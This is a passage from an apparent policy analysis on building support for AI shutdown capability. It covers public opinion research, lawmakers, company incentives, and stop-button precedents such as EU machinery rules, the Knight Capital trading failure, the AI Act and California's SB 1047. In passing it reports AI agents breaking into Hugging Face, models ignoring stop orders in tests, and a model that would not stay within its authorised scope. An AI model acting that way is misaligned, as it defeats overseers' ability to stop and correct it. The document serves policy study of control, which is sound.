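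Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the result to how close a danger seems to people's own lives. They argue that reminders of death make people defensive, and that nobody has experienced anything like an AI takeover. In their view, the 1983 film *The Day After* could move audiences about nuclear war because people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the bombing of European cities. They admit that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI. If they are right, the reliability argument may have the same weakness as the extinction argument, because few people run a purchasing agent, and a transfer out of a food wholesaler's payroll account is remote to everyone except the staff waiting to be paid.

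An advocate could make shutdown feel more relevant to the public by talking about a chatbot that harms children and that its maker will not withdraw. The public might well respond, but this is a child-protection argument and supports a different rule. Parents would want someone outside the company to be able to order the withdrawal, whereas the wholesaler's losses are mainly a reason for better technical means inside the company. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about particular harms will lead to general measures. They list testing before release, independent audits, liability rules and transparency, but not an off switch. They also warn that a campaign could end with only superficial measures, such as age restrictions on chatbots.

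Their method is also limited because it forces people to choose between messages, so it would produce a ranking even if none of the 18 moved anyone to act. Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, describes experiments that measure action as well in its Manifund funding appeal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. The experiments present different AI harms, then record what people intend to do and what they actually do, such as signing a petition. The group's randomised trial of March 2026 involved 3,467 British adults. Extinction again came last, scoring 14 on an index of willingness to act where environmental harms scored 100. Job losses, which won the American test, scored only 58. Both studies suggest that extinction is a poor way to mobilise people, but they differ on what works best.

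Most US adults see at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity, even though extinction messages score poorly. In mid-September 2026 the polling firm Public First questioned 2,064 US adults for Politico. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Together these groups make up the 63% quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. The total was 61% on the right and 72% on the left, so an advocate who mentions catastrophe does not automatically lose conservatives. About half of respondents thought that AI executives sincerely believe their own warnings, and 26% called the warnings marketing, according to the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*.

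The message tests and the poll are compatible, because people can believe in a danger without making it a political priority. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) points out that a quarter of all voters expected extinction and still did not rank AI as an important issue. Advocates may therefore find it easier to persuade people that catastrophe is possible than to get them to act on it. If so, they would gain little by avoiding the subject of catastrophe, because doubt that it could happen is not what holds most people back.

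Both message tests came before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so their results may be out of date. Trippenbach and colleagues found that internet searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through years of expert warnings, then rose in August 2025 when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots. They treat the search data as only illustrative. Still, a widely reported failure may do more to win support for an off switch than any choice of argument, and it would help advocates whether they argue from reliability or from catastrophe.

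Polls also show broad support for safety rules in general. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 86% of Americans supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. 52% worried more about people using AI to do harm, and 33% worried more about autonomous agents. An off switch is useful against both, but an advocate who talks only about disobedient agents is addressing the less common worry. 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so a company's assurance that it can stop its own systems may not convince much of the public.

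Support for stronger measures depends on the options pollsters offer. Politico's respondents favoured pausing development over continuing it by 48% to 31%. When Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options, only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reports that Americans want to slow development rather than stop it. But these questions all concern developing new systems. A pause would leave the wholesaler's agent running, and someone who opposes a pause might still support making every company prove that it can stop the agents it already has.

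Advocates might also leave out catastrophe for fear that it will distract people from ordinary failures. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the result. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing and, in the later experiments, how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

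In Hoes and Gilardi's first experiment, reading about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and in their third by 0.25. It did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, participants who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed significance after a correction for the number of tests (*p* = 0.051). But when Hoes and Gilardi tried to replicate this with 4,800 new participants, the rating rose by a negligible 0.11. In all groups, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

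So an advocate can probably mention extinction to the public without making ordinary failures seem less important. The experiments do not address the ethics researchers' complaint about diverted money, and they measured only the effect of reading five headlines in one sitting, which may differ from the effect of several years of news coverage.

### Lawmakers

Trippenbach and colleagues observe that elites and institutions mostly determine policy when the public pays little attention to an issue. If that holds for shutdown rules, whether an argument convinces a few dozen legislators and their staff matters more than how well it polls.

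The campaign group ControlAI tells UK parliamentarians directly that AI could cause human extinction. Supporters credit its team of three with persuading more than 100 parliamentarians from different parties to back AI safety measures publicly. If the extinction argument is what persuaded them, the catastrophe premise is less of an obstacle in Westminster than advocates of reliability framing assume.

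Public endorsements are easy to count, but it is much harder to establish why parliamentarians gave them. Some were probably worried already, and those who agree to a briefing on extinction are likely to be more receptive than those who decline. We also need to know how many meetings were held, because 100 endorsements from 150 meetings would mean something very different from 100 out of 1,000. Most importantly, the campaign had no comparison group of similar parliamentarians who heard only about reliability, so we can't tell whether that argument would have won more endorsements or fewer. Giving an endorsement is also easier for a politician than voting for a rule that companies oppose.

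American evidence is mostly of the same kind, and Soares's anecdotes about elected officials are mixed. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) write in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that highly capable AI has made lawmakers, among others, fear catastrophe. Some alarm crosses party lines. Speakers at a September 2026 forum in Washington, headlined by the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, called for a much stronger political response to AI, according to Common Dreams.

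Other politicians are unmoved. The Blaze reports that Sanders proposed a bill to ban the development of superintelligence, and that President Trump rejected the idea on the grounds that America should lead the AI race. The reliability argument seems better suited to a lawmaker who shares Trump's view because advocates who use it ask for less. A company can rehearse stopping its agents without slowing its research. A ban on superintelligence would meet the same objection even if its sponsors never mentioned extinction, and a lawmaker who wants to win the race could accept a shutdown drill from an advocate who admits to fearing catastrophe. If an advocate changes both the reason and the request and then succeeds, they cannot tell which change persuaded the lawmaker.

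### AI researchers

Researchers matter to the strategy because they would do the work and because companies and governments ask their advice. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. In a small experiment on wording, they asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, compared with how much it does now. One group saw four examples of this research: making machine-learning systems easier to interpret, studying long-term existential risks, formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets its specification), and policy research. The other group saw the same four and a fifth, finding and reducing bias in AI models. The two groups' answers did not differ detectably (*p* = 0.564, with 1,329 respondents in all).

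Both versions listed existential risk, so the experiment did not test what would happen if an advocate left it out, and the result does not prove that researchers are indifferent to framing. The experiment came closer to testing whether a broader definition attracts people who care about fairness. Apparently it makes almost no difference. The gap between the groups was 0.03 standard deviations, and if the groups were about the same size, a true gap of much more than 0.14 would be hard to reconcile with the data. The mention of existential risk may have put some people off, but about 70% of respondents still wanted safety research to have a higher priority.

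Other answers in the survey suggest that these researchers are less hostile to the idea of catastrophic risk than the reliability strategy implies. About 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if machines came to outperform people at every task. Yet about 55% of those asked attributed people's concerns about future AI risks largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Presumably some researchers take the danger seriously but distrust the way others talk about it. They may prefer a sober proposal about agents that exceed their instructions to an alarming one, whatever their own estimate of the risk.

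The wording of the question affected researchers' estimates of the danger. Grace and colleagues asked some of them how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the average answer was 16.2%. Others answered a version that specified the cause as people's inability to control advanced AI systems, and their average was 19.4%. The difference is larger than chance alone would usually produce. The answers are inconsistent, since losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction. Perhaps a specific cause makes a danger easier to imagine. Shutdown research is supposed to prevent loss of control, so this is a small sign that an advocate can mention that danger to machine-learning researchers with little risk of weakening the case.

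Like voters, researchers who believe a problem is serious do not always make it a priority. More than half of the researchers called alignment a very important problem or among the most important in the field, but they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. The reliability argument could be useful even to people who accept the catastrophe premise, because it gives them a reason to start now.

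Only 15% of the researchers Grace and colleagues contacted took the survey, and they answered before companies began giving agents access to real accounts at any significant scale. They had all published in one of six leading venues for AI research, none of which is devoted to AI ethics. The survey therefore provides very little evidence about AI ethics researchers, whom the strategy most needs to win over. The best evidence of how they would react is still what they have written in their disputes with alignment researchers.

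### Companies and funders

A company that bears the losses when an agent fails to stop has a financial reason to pay for reliable shutdown. The wholesaler loses money on stray orders and may owe compensation to staff whose wages have disappeared. A large customer could refuse to sign a contract until the wholesaler demonstrates that it can stop its agent, and an insurer could offer a lower premium on the same condition. Any of these would give the director a reason to act, whatever he thinks about extinction. CrowdStrike already sells a kill switch for agents, which suggests that security firms expect some buyers to reason this way, but only sales would show whether companies have been persuaded.

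Developers of AI models have a further reason to care about reliability, because they may be unable to sell a model they cannot control. In September 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Staying within scope is a different property from stopping when told to. A purchasing agent might exceed its instructions but still stop when a clerk objects, or it might follow its instructions but ignore an order to stop. But both properties are aspects of control, and the case shows that a failure of control can keep a product off the market.

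OpenAI's decision to shelve the model supports the view that developers will sometimes spend money on controllability without any outside advocate asking them to, but it does not show which argument persuaded the company. Concern about lawsuits and angry customers would have been a reason to shelve the model, as would concern that a more capable successor might escape. The Hugging Face break-in, about two months earlier, gave OpenAI reasons of both kinds.

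If companies would pay for reliability anyway, an advocate who argues from reliability is winning money that was already coming. Economists and charity evaluators call this issue *additionality*, meaning how much happens only because of an intervention. A consultant who persuades a hundred companies to buy revocable passwords has achieved very little if 95 of them were about to buy them.

The strength of the objection depends on who benefits. Suppose a stand-down drill costs the wholesaler $5,000 a year and saves it $20,000. A competent director will probably introduce the drill eventually, so the consultant has at most brought the decision forward. Now suppose that a shared set of shutdown tests, like the one Biyani and colleagues built, would cost $500,000 and save each of 200 companies $5,000. The total savings would be $1 million, twice the cost, but no single company would save nearly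 enough to pay for the tests, and each can hope that another will. If the reliability argument persuades a foundation, a government or a trade association to pay, the money probably wouldn't have been spent on the tests otherwise.

Losses that fall on outsiders create a similar gap. If a runaway agent costs the wholesaler $3,000 and its suppliers $10,000, a director who looks only at the company's accounts won't spend $5,000 to prevent it. A liability rule that made the wholesaler pay for its suppliers' losses would change his mind. So an advocate may achieve more by making the reliability argument to a legislature than to the company, even though the company has to do the work.

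Companies may well pay for a dependable way to stop their agents only after an expensive failure, in which case persuading them to pay two years earlier is a gain. The objection also depends on directors knowing what their agents can do wrong. A director who has never considered that his purchasing agent could reach the payroll account will not spend money to prevent it, and pointing out the risk may be the most useful thing the consultant does.

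The reliability argument tends to work best on the companies that least need persuading. The stronger a company's financial reason to fund a piece of shutdown research, the easier it is to persuade, but the more likely it is to have paid for the work anyway. Money for corrigibility research is much more likely to be money that would not otherwise have been spent, but few companies have a financial reason to provide it. An advocate who judges her success by how much money companies commit will therefore overestimate it, and may be drawn towards projects that least need her help.

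Unlike companies, charitable and public funders do not expect to recover their money through fewer stray orders. Reliability could appeal to them as a public good, like road safety research, but it could also lead them to conclude that industry should pay. An advocate would then need to explain why the benefits would spread too widely for any one company to pay for them, or why the danger is large enough to justify charity, which would bring back the catastrophe premise.

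### What a direct test would look like

Experiments support the claims that extinction is a poor theme for getting the public to act and that reading about it does not consistently make people care less about present harms. The claims about lawmakers rest on anecdotes and campaigners' successes, and those about companies rest on reasoning about incentives and a few cases. None of the experiments showed participants a proposal about shutdown. A direct test of the reliability argument may not exist yet, though it would be fairly easy to design.

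*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offers a model. In this survey experiment, respondents compared two proposed AI regulations, said which they preferred and rated their support for each. The proposals varied in their purpose (protecting people from AI harms or strengthening innovation), in who would write the rules (governments or technology firms) and in whether the rules would be national or international. Because these features varied independently, researchers can estimate how much each one affects support.

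A test for shutdown would give every group the same rule, such as an annual shutdown drill with published results, and vary only the reason for it. One group would read about stray orders and another about losing control of advanced AI. A third would read the stray-orders argument plus the consultant's sentence about her larger fears, and a fourth would read the rule with no reason. If the third group supported the drill almost as much as the first, advocates would have little to gain from hiding their larger fears. The researchers could then tell the first group about the advocate's other motive and ask again, to measure how much support she loses when her allies find out.

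Such a test would be cheap to run on the public. Manifund lists a budget of $13,175 for recruiting participants in Social Change Lab's British and American experiments. To have a good chance of detecting a rise in petition signatures from 25% to 30%, researchers would need about 1,250 people in each of four groups, or 5,000 in all. Online panels can supply that many voters, but not that many finance directors, legislators or AI ethics researchers, the audiences for which the strategy was devised. Researchers could instead send a few hundred of them a real invitation, such as a request to join a shutdown drill, vary only the stated reason, and compare how many accept. A sample that small would reveal only large differences, but that may be enough, since advocates who give up their main argument to win these people over presumably expect a large difference.

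## Stop-button rules already justified by ordinary failures

EU law requires emergency stops on machines and a way to cancel a trading program's orders, and it will eventually require a "stop" button on some AI systems. The reasons for these rules are injuries, financial losses and malfunctions. Nobody seems to have run an experiment on legislators, so the rules are the best evidence that lawmakers will accept a shutdown requirement that doesn't depend on predicting a catastrophe. However, a rule written for a saw or a share-trading program may leave out much of what worries people who study AI agents.

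### Emergency stops on machines

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, known as the Machinery Regulation, makes manufacturers responsible for stop controls and distinguishes normal, operational and emergency stops. An operational stop leaves the power on. An emergency stop must be easy to see and reach, and must halt the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating a new danger. Releasing the button must not restart the machine. Manufacturers may omit the emergency stop where it would not reduce the risk, for example because the machine would take just as long to stop. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to IBF Solutions, a firm that advises on machine safety. Until then, a 2006 directive imposes very similar duties.

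Engineers take the details from ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops. It allows a designer either to cut the power at once or to bring the machine to a controlled halt before cutting it. A heavy drum may keep turning for a minute without power, while a powered brake could stop it in seconds, so the designer must work out which method leaves the machine in a safe state. Perez's chemical plant poses the same problem on a larger scale.

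To show compliance, the manufacturer assesses its own design, keeps a technical file and signs a declaration. If it has followed a standard that the EU recognises, authorities presume that the design meets the legal requirement. Most manufacturers can do this without an outside inspector, but a summary by the European Parliament lists six riskier categories that need one. These include safety components that use machine learning and can change their own behaviour. So if a company wants a learning system to decide when a robot arm must stop, an outside inspector has to examine that system first. EU lawmakers were wary of putting machine learning inside an off switch for reasons that did not depend on a theory about machines resisting shutdown.

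Anyone within reach of an emergency stop also has the authority to press it. The wholesaler's clerk can't be sure of having the authority to stop the purchasing agent when it starts moving money out of payroll.

### Cutting off a trading program

Algorithmic trading is closer to the wholesaler's situation, because a program can spend a firm's money faster than anyone can follow. *Article 12 Kill functionality* of the EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires an investment firm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue it uses. The firm must also know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order, so it can stop one faulty program without cancelling its other orders.

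The EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2017), considers this power essential, particularly when an algorithm is "not behaving as expected". ESMA also says the rule does not require firms to connect all their systems to a single button. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms to check their own compliance through annual self-assessment and stress tests.

Exchanges also need a kill function. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), an exchange cancels a member's unexecuted orders if the member asks and cannot cancel them itself, if the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or if the exchange or a regulator has ordered a suspension. This gives someone outside the firm the means and authority to stop its program. For the wholesaler, the equivalent would be a bank that could freeze the purchasing agent's payments when nobody at the company could.

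The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010 for brokers with direct access to exchanges. These brokers must have controls that block an order before it reaches the market if it would breach a preset credit or capital limit, or if it looks erroneous or duplicated. They must also keep a written description of the controls and review them at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify them annually. The SEC said the rule was meant to protect the brokers themselves, other traders and the stability of the financial system. It has warned of "potentially catastrophic consequences" when firms neglect their technology, but it means financial ruin, which is far less severe than the catastrophes invoked in arguments for AI shutdown research.

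The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes in detail what happened to a broker without an adequate cut-off. In July 2012 Knight, which handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, installed new software on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to the market. A technician missed the eighth. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and on 1 August a setting meant for the new software activated the old code. The old code used to count the shares traded and stop when a customer's order was complete, but in 2005 Knight had moved the counter without retesting the code. So when 212 customer orders came in, the server kept sending orders to the market for them.

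In about 45 minutes Knight made more than 4 million trades. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost over $460 million on these positions. Senior staff had seen the positions growing when the market opened, but Knight had no procedure for halting the system and no clear guidance on when to disconnect it, so its engineers searched for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempted repair they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers run the old code too.

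Knight's loss of $460 million, spread over 45 minutes, averages $10.2 million a minute. At that rate, a cut-off after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million, saving $409 million, and a cut-off after ten minutes would have saved $358 million. These figures indicate only the scale of the saving, because Knight did not lose money at a steady rate. It built up positions during those 45 minutes and realised the loss on them later.

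An automatic limit could have stopped the orders much sooner than a person could. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions collected, but nothing blocked further orders when the account passed it. The positions reached $6.65 billion, growing by about $2.5 million a second on average, so the account would have passed its limit within a second. That limit may have been too tight to enforce, since the account also held positions from other sources. But even a $100 million limit would have stopped the orders after about 40 seconds at the average rate, and the loss would have been roughly $7 million if it was proportionate to the size of the positions.

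Cancelling unexecuted orders would have helped Knight less, because the damage came from orders the market had already filled. Knight needed to stop sending new orders. A separate article of the same regulation also requires EU traders to apply limits before orders go out. The wholesaler needs both controls for its agent, since cancelling tonight's pending payments does little if the agent can make new ones in the morning.

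Knight's case also bears on the objection that companies will pay for reliable shutdown without any persuasion. Knight had a strong financial reason to install a cut-off and knew how to build one, since some strategies in one of its trading groups already shut down automatically when they passed their limits. The previous October, it had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks traded on test data by mistake, and it had fixed little beyond that particular fault. The market access rule had begun to apply more than a year before the disaster, but Knight still had no working cut-off, despite both its legal duty and its own interest. It paid $12 million, less than 3% of what it lost in the disaster, to settle the charges in what SEC (2013) described as the agency's first enforcement action under the rule.

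An advocate of shutdown research can fairly cite Knight as a company that overlooked a cheap precaution. But the SEC also concluded that a simple double-check of the software installation could have prevented the episode. Someone who cares only about ordinary losses may decide to spend the money on better testing rather than a better off switch.

### The AI Act's "stop" button and its postponement

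Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies the idea of an emergency stop to AI systems the Act classes as high-risk. Some are high-risk because they have a use listed in Annex III, such as hiring, border control or running the electricity supply. Others are safety components of products such as lifts and medical devices, which are already covered by safety laws listed in Annex I, or are such products themselves.

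The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can intervene or "interrupt the system through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that stops it in a safe state. The provider is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse the system's output, and to remain aware that people tend to trust machines too much. The drafters apparently had in mind a faulty program and an official who might not notice the fault, rather than a program that resists the official.

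The EU's stop-button rule would cover a program that screens visa applications for an EU government, but not the wholesaler's purchasing agent, because buying stock isn't a listed use. The reliability argument is strongest for agents that spend a company's money, so the rule leaves out one of the argument's best applications.

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider has to assess whether it meets the requirements. For most uses in Annex III, the provider can do this itself, and following a recognised standard creates a presumption that it has complied. Those standards matter a great deal because Article 14 sets no time limit for the halt, prescribes no test and does not define a safe state. The standards are late, and although Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published a guide to Article 14, following it does not create the same presumption.

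EU lawmakers gave ordinary reasons for the high-risk rules in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), listing bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy or robustness, attacks by outsiders and a lack of transparency. The AI Act's preamble mentions problems of control and alignment in connection with the most capable general-purpose models, but the stop-button duty does not depend on that passage.

The 2026 regulation, usually called the AI Omnibus, also postponed the duty. Article 14 was due to apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026, and will now apply from 2 December 2027. For AI in the products covered by Annex I, it was delayed by a year to 2 August 2028. So in October 2026 the AI Act does not yet oblige any company to provide a stop button. The lawmakers explained that standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready, and that keeping the original date would have raised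 costs too much.

Many systems will be exempt from the duty even after those dates. A provider that has sold a single unit of a system by then can keep selling the same model without a stop button until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so AI intended only for convenience or efficiency does not count as performing a safety function. It also removed machinery from the Act's direct scope, and the AI requirements will instead appear in the Machinery Regulation, according to a memorandum held by the Northern Ireland Assembly. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to bring them into effect there.

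None of these changes was a response to talk of extinction. Arguing for a rule on grounds of reliability avoids one objection, but companies can still object that the rule costs too much or comes too soon, and in this case lawmakers largely agreed with them.

### How Montana's shutdown duty disappeared

The Montana Legislature removed a shutdown duty from its *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) before passing it. The bill was meant to protect people's right to own and use computing equipment from government restrictions, but as introduced in January 2025 it also covered critical infrastructure that an AI system controls in whole or in part. It required whoever used the system to be able to disable its control and return to human control "within a reasonable amount of time". They also had to consider the disruption that a full shutdown might cause, and to carry out yearly reviews and tests of a plan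 for running the facility without the AI.

This was close to an ideal example of a reliability rule. It covered shutdown capability, a safe state and regular rehearsal. It came closest to arguing from catastrophe in its preamble, which said that industry leaders saw a high risk to public health and safety in some uses of powerful computing.

While the bill was in a Senate committee, its sponsor, Daniel Zolnikov, asked for the amendment that removed the duty. No reason appears in the Montana Legislature's record of the amendment. The governor signed the bill on 16 April, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). The final text, the Montana Legislature's *SB 212* (2025), only requires the user of the AI system to write a reasonable risk management policy after putting the system to work. The policy must take account of a recognised framework, and a plan prepared under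 federal requirements is enough. The policy need not include any means of shutdown, and nobody has to test it. The requirement applies only to AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", which the law does not define.

The amendment may also make it harder to bring the duty back. Under the new law, a Montana agency or town that restricts lawful computing must show that the restriction is necessary and serves a compelling government interest. The original bill listed the ability to shut down AI-run infrastructure as one such interest. The second version from the Montana Legislature replaced that example with the development of a risk management policy. Because the list is not exhaustive, a town that wanted to require an off switch at its waterworks could still argue that it had a compelling interest, but it could no longer cite shutdown as a listed example.

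MultiState, which tracks state legislation, noted that the amendment had softened the bill from requiring a shutdown to requiring a policy. In January 2026 the Montana Free Press tracker still described the law as "requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure".

Montana's bill shows that people may still object when advocates leave out catastrophe. Zolnikov removed a duty he had introduced himself, though nothing in it required him to believe that AI might kill anyone. He may have given in to companies, worried about the cost, or decided that the duty did not belong in a bill against restrictions. A more alarming argument might have saved the duty, or it might have defeated the whole bill. One bill is also too little evidence to judge how often this happens.

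### What the precedents support

These laws show that legislators and regulators will require shutdown capability for ordinary reasons, at least where people already know what stopping should achieve. A saw's blade has to stop turning, and a broker's trading program should send no more orders. It is less clear what should happen when the wholesaler stops an agent that is halfway through a negotiation and has handed part of the work to another agent. Engineers have not had decades to work that out.

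The precedents also offer little evidence about persuasion. Machine makers and regulators had a long record of injuries to work from, and nobody had to choose between a modest argument and an alarming one. Lawmakers may need a similar record before they act on AI agents. The market access rule is a partly encouraging exception, since the SEC adopted it almost two years before Knight's loss. There is a selection problem too, because laws in force are easy to find, while modest proposals that failed in committee are usually much harder to trace than Montana's.

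All of these rules assume a system that does not resist being stopped. Knight's server sent millions of unwanted orders, but once Knight had disconnected it, it could not have looked for another way into the market. Engineers can estimate an emergency stop's reliability from the failure rates of its switches and relays because nothing in the machine acts to defeat them. These cases are not comparable to an agent that can find a way around its controls. The stop-button rules are therefore evidence that lawmakers will address shutdown capability, but not that they will address shutdown compliance, let alone pay for research on corrigibility.

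Article 14 may leave room for shutdown tests, however, because it describes a result. If an AI system delays or evades an order to stop, its overseers cannot interrupt it, and the provider has not met the requirement, whatever the cause. The experts who write the standards could therefore ask for tests like those of Biyani and colleagues, which order a model to stop in the middle of a task. An advocate could propose such tests without mentioning catastrophe, since some of today's models do ignore such orders. Testing for deliberate resistance by much more capable systems would be harder to justify, because the other experts would reasonably ask why anyone should expect it, and much of the answer comes from the theory behind the catastrophe argument.

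## The full-shutdown clause in California's SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill with a shutdown duty that was openly justified by the risk of catastrophe. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The veto gives advocates little reason to think that lawmakers accept an off switch to prevent injuries or trading losses, as in Europe's stop-button rules, but reject one to prevent mass death. The bill's successive drafts, the objections to it and the law that California adopted a year later fit that explanation badly.

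### What developers would have had to build

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models". A new model was covered if training it took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost over $100 million in computing power. Further training of a covered model could create another if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Nobody was known to have trained a model that large when the legislature debated the bill. The European Audiovisual Observatory quotes Wiener as saying that such models "do not exist today but will exist in the near future".

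SB 1047 would have required a developer, before starting to train a covered model, to protect it against theft and misuse, write a safety and security protocol, and "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown". The bill defined a full shutdown as "the cessation of operation" of the model's training, the model itself and all its derivatives, so long as the developer controlled them. Derivatives included unmodified copies. The protocol had to describe when the developer would carry out a full shutdown, and the developer had to consider whether the shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year.

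A separate clause covered companies that rent out large computing clusters. If a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the company had to be able to shut down any machines that customer was using to train or run models.

The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm". This meant mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also meant harm on the same scale from a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms of comparable severity also counted. Even Knight Capital's loss of about $460 million in 2012 would have fallen below the bill's threshold.

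The bill's opening findings warn about weapons of mass destruction but do not mention extinction. However, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a supportive analysis for a June hearing, opens with a letter in which current and former employees of AI companies warn of a loss of control over AI "potentially resulting in human extinction". The committee's staff repeated those words when they called the bill a strong framework for oversight.

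The clause was technically modest. It required developers to be able to shut a model down but did not address whether the model would comply. Developers did not have to test whether a model would resist or rehearse a shutdown, and the only time limit was the word "promptly". The decision to shut a model down would have stayed mostly with the developer, under conditions it wrote itself. Earlier drafts had expressly allowed a court to order a full shutdown or the deletion of a model. Calvin explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the August amendments no longer named these remedies, although a court could still have issued an injunction. Calvin was a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three sponsors.

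The August amendments also limited the penalties. For a first violation, a developer could be fined up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or $10 million if that cost was $100 million, but only if the violation had harmed someone, led to property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that never built the off switch might therefore have paid nothing until one of these things happened. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) reports that the AI company Anthropic had asked for this change, and describes the change as a significant loss of protection.

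The bill required audits and an off switch in addition to annual safety reports, and it prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Soares understates this when he describes the bill as more or less a request for the reports, but he is right that people who feared extinction had settled for much less than that fear would justify.

An advocate who argued only from reliability could have proposed almost the same shutdown clause. The catastrophe premise had more effect on who had to comply. A food wholesaler that uses an AI purchasing agent does not train models at the scale the bill covered, so the bill would have imposed no duty on it. The clause would also have been little help to a clerk trying to stop the agent. The developer could have shut down the underlying model, but that would have cut off every other customer too.

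### Copies that the developer does not control

The legislature amended the bill at least nine times between March and August and repeatedly changed the definition of a full shutdown. Most of the changes concerned copies of a model that the developer no longer controlled.

In *On the Proposed California SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read the February version as covering only copies of a model in the developer's possession and control. He objected that this was too weak, because in a real emergency a shutdown has to work everywhere, "whether you control it or not".

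By 16 April, the California Legislature had loosened the draft's definition of a full shutdown to stopping all copies and derivatives on computers in the "custody, control, or possession of a person". The drafters probably meant the developer, but they had defined "person" to include any individual or company. Read literally, the draft required the developer to have a way to stop a copy on a stranger's computer.

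By 5 June the definition referred to computers held by the developer or by the operator of a computing cluster. It also excluded models available under a licence that the developer had not individually granted or negotiated, such as a typical open-source licence. The California Chamber of Commerce, which led the business opposition, complained that this exclusion was hard to interpret and too narrow.

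The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then rewrote the definition, and the new version appeared on 20 June. A full shutdown now meant stopping the training of a covered model, "a covered model" itself, or all derivatives "controlled by a developer". The committee wanted to let companies build the off switch into the hardware that runs a model instead of into the model. Its staff assured the open-source community that the models they downloaded would not contain "an immutable kill switch". But the rewrite also deleted the licence exclusion and put no limit on the words "a covered model", which gave open-source developers a new reason to worry.

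The same committee also widened the duty by removing an exemption. Earlier drafts let a developer avoid the shutdown requirement, and most of the others, by determining that its model would not have hazardous capabilities. The committee agreed with the Chamber of Commerce that nobody could sensibly make that judgement about a model that did not exist yet.

The August amendments applied the phrase "controlled by a developer" to the covered model as well. The final definition required a developer to be able to stop "all" of the listed items, where the June version said "any".

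| Version | What a full shutdown had to stop | Did it include a copy that a stranger had downloaded? |
|---|---|---|
| 16 April | All copies held by "a person" | Yes, on a literal reading |
| 5 June | Copies held by the developer or a cluster operator, except under a standard public licence | No, if it came with such a licence |
| 20 June | "A covered model", and derivatives that the developer controlled | Probably not, but the wording was unclear |
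| August | The covered model and its derivatives, if the developer controlled them | No |

### Whether the clause threatened open-source AI

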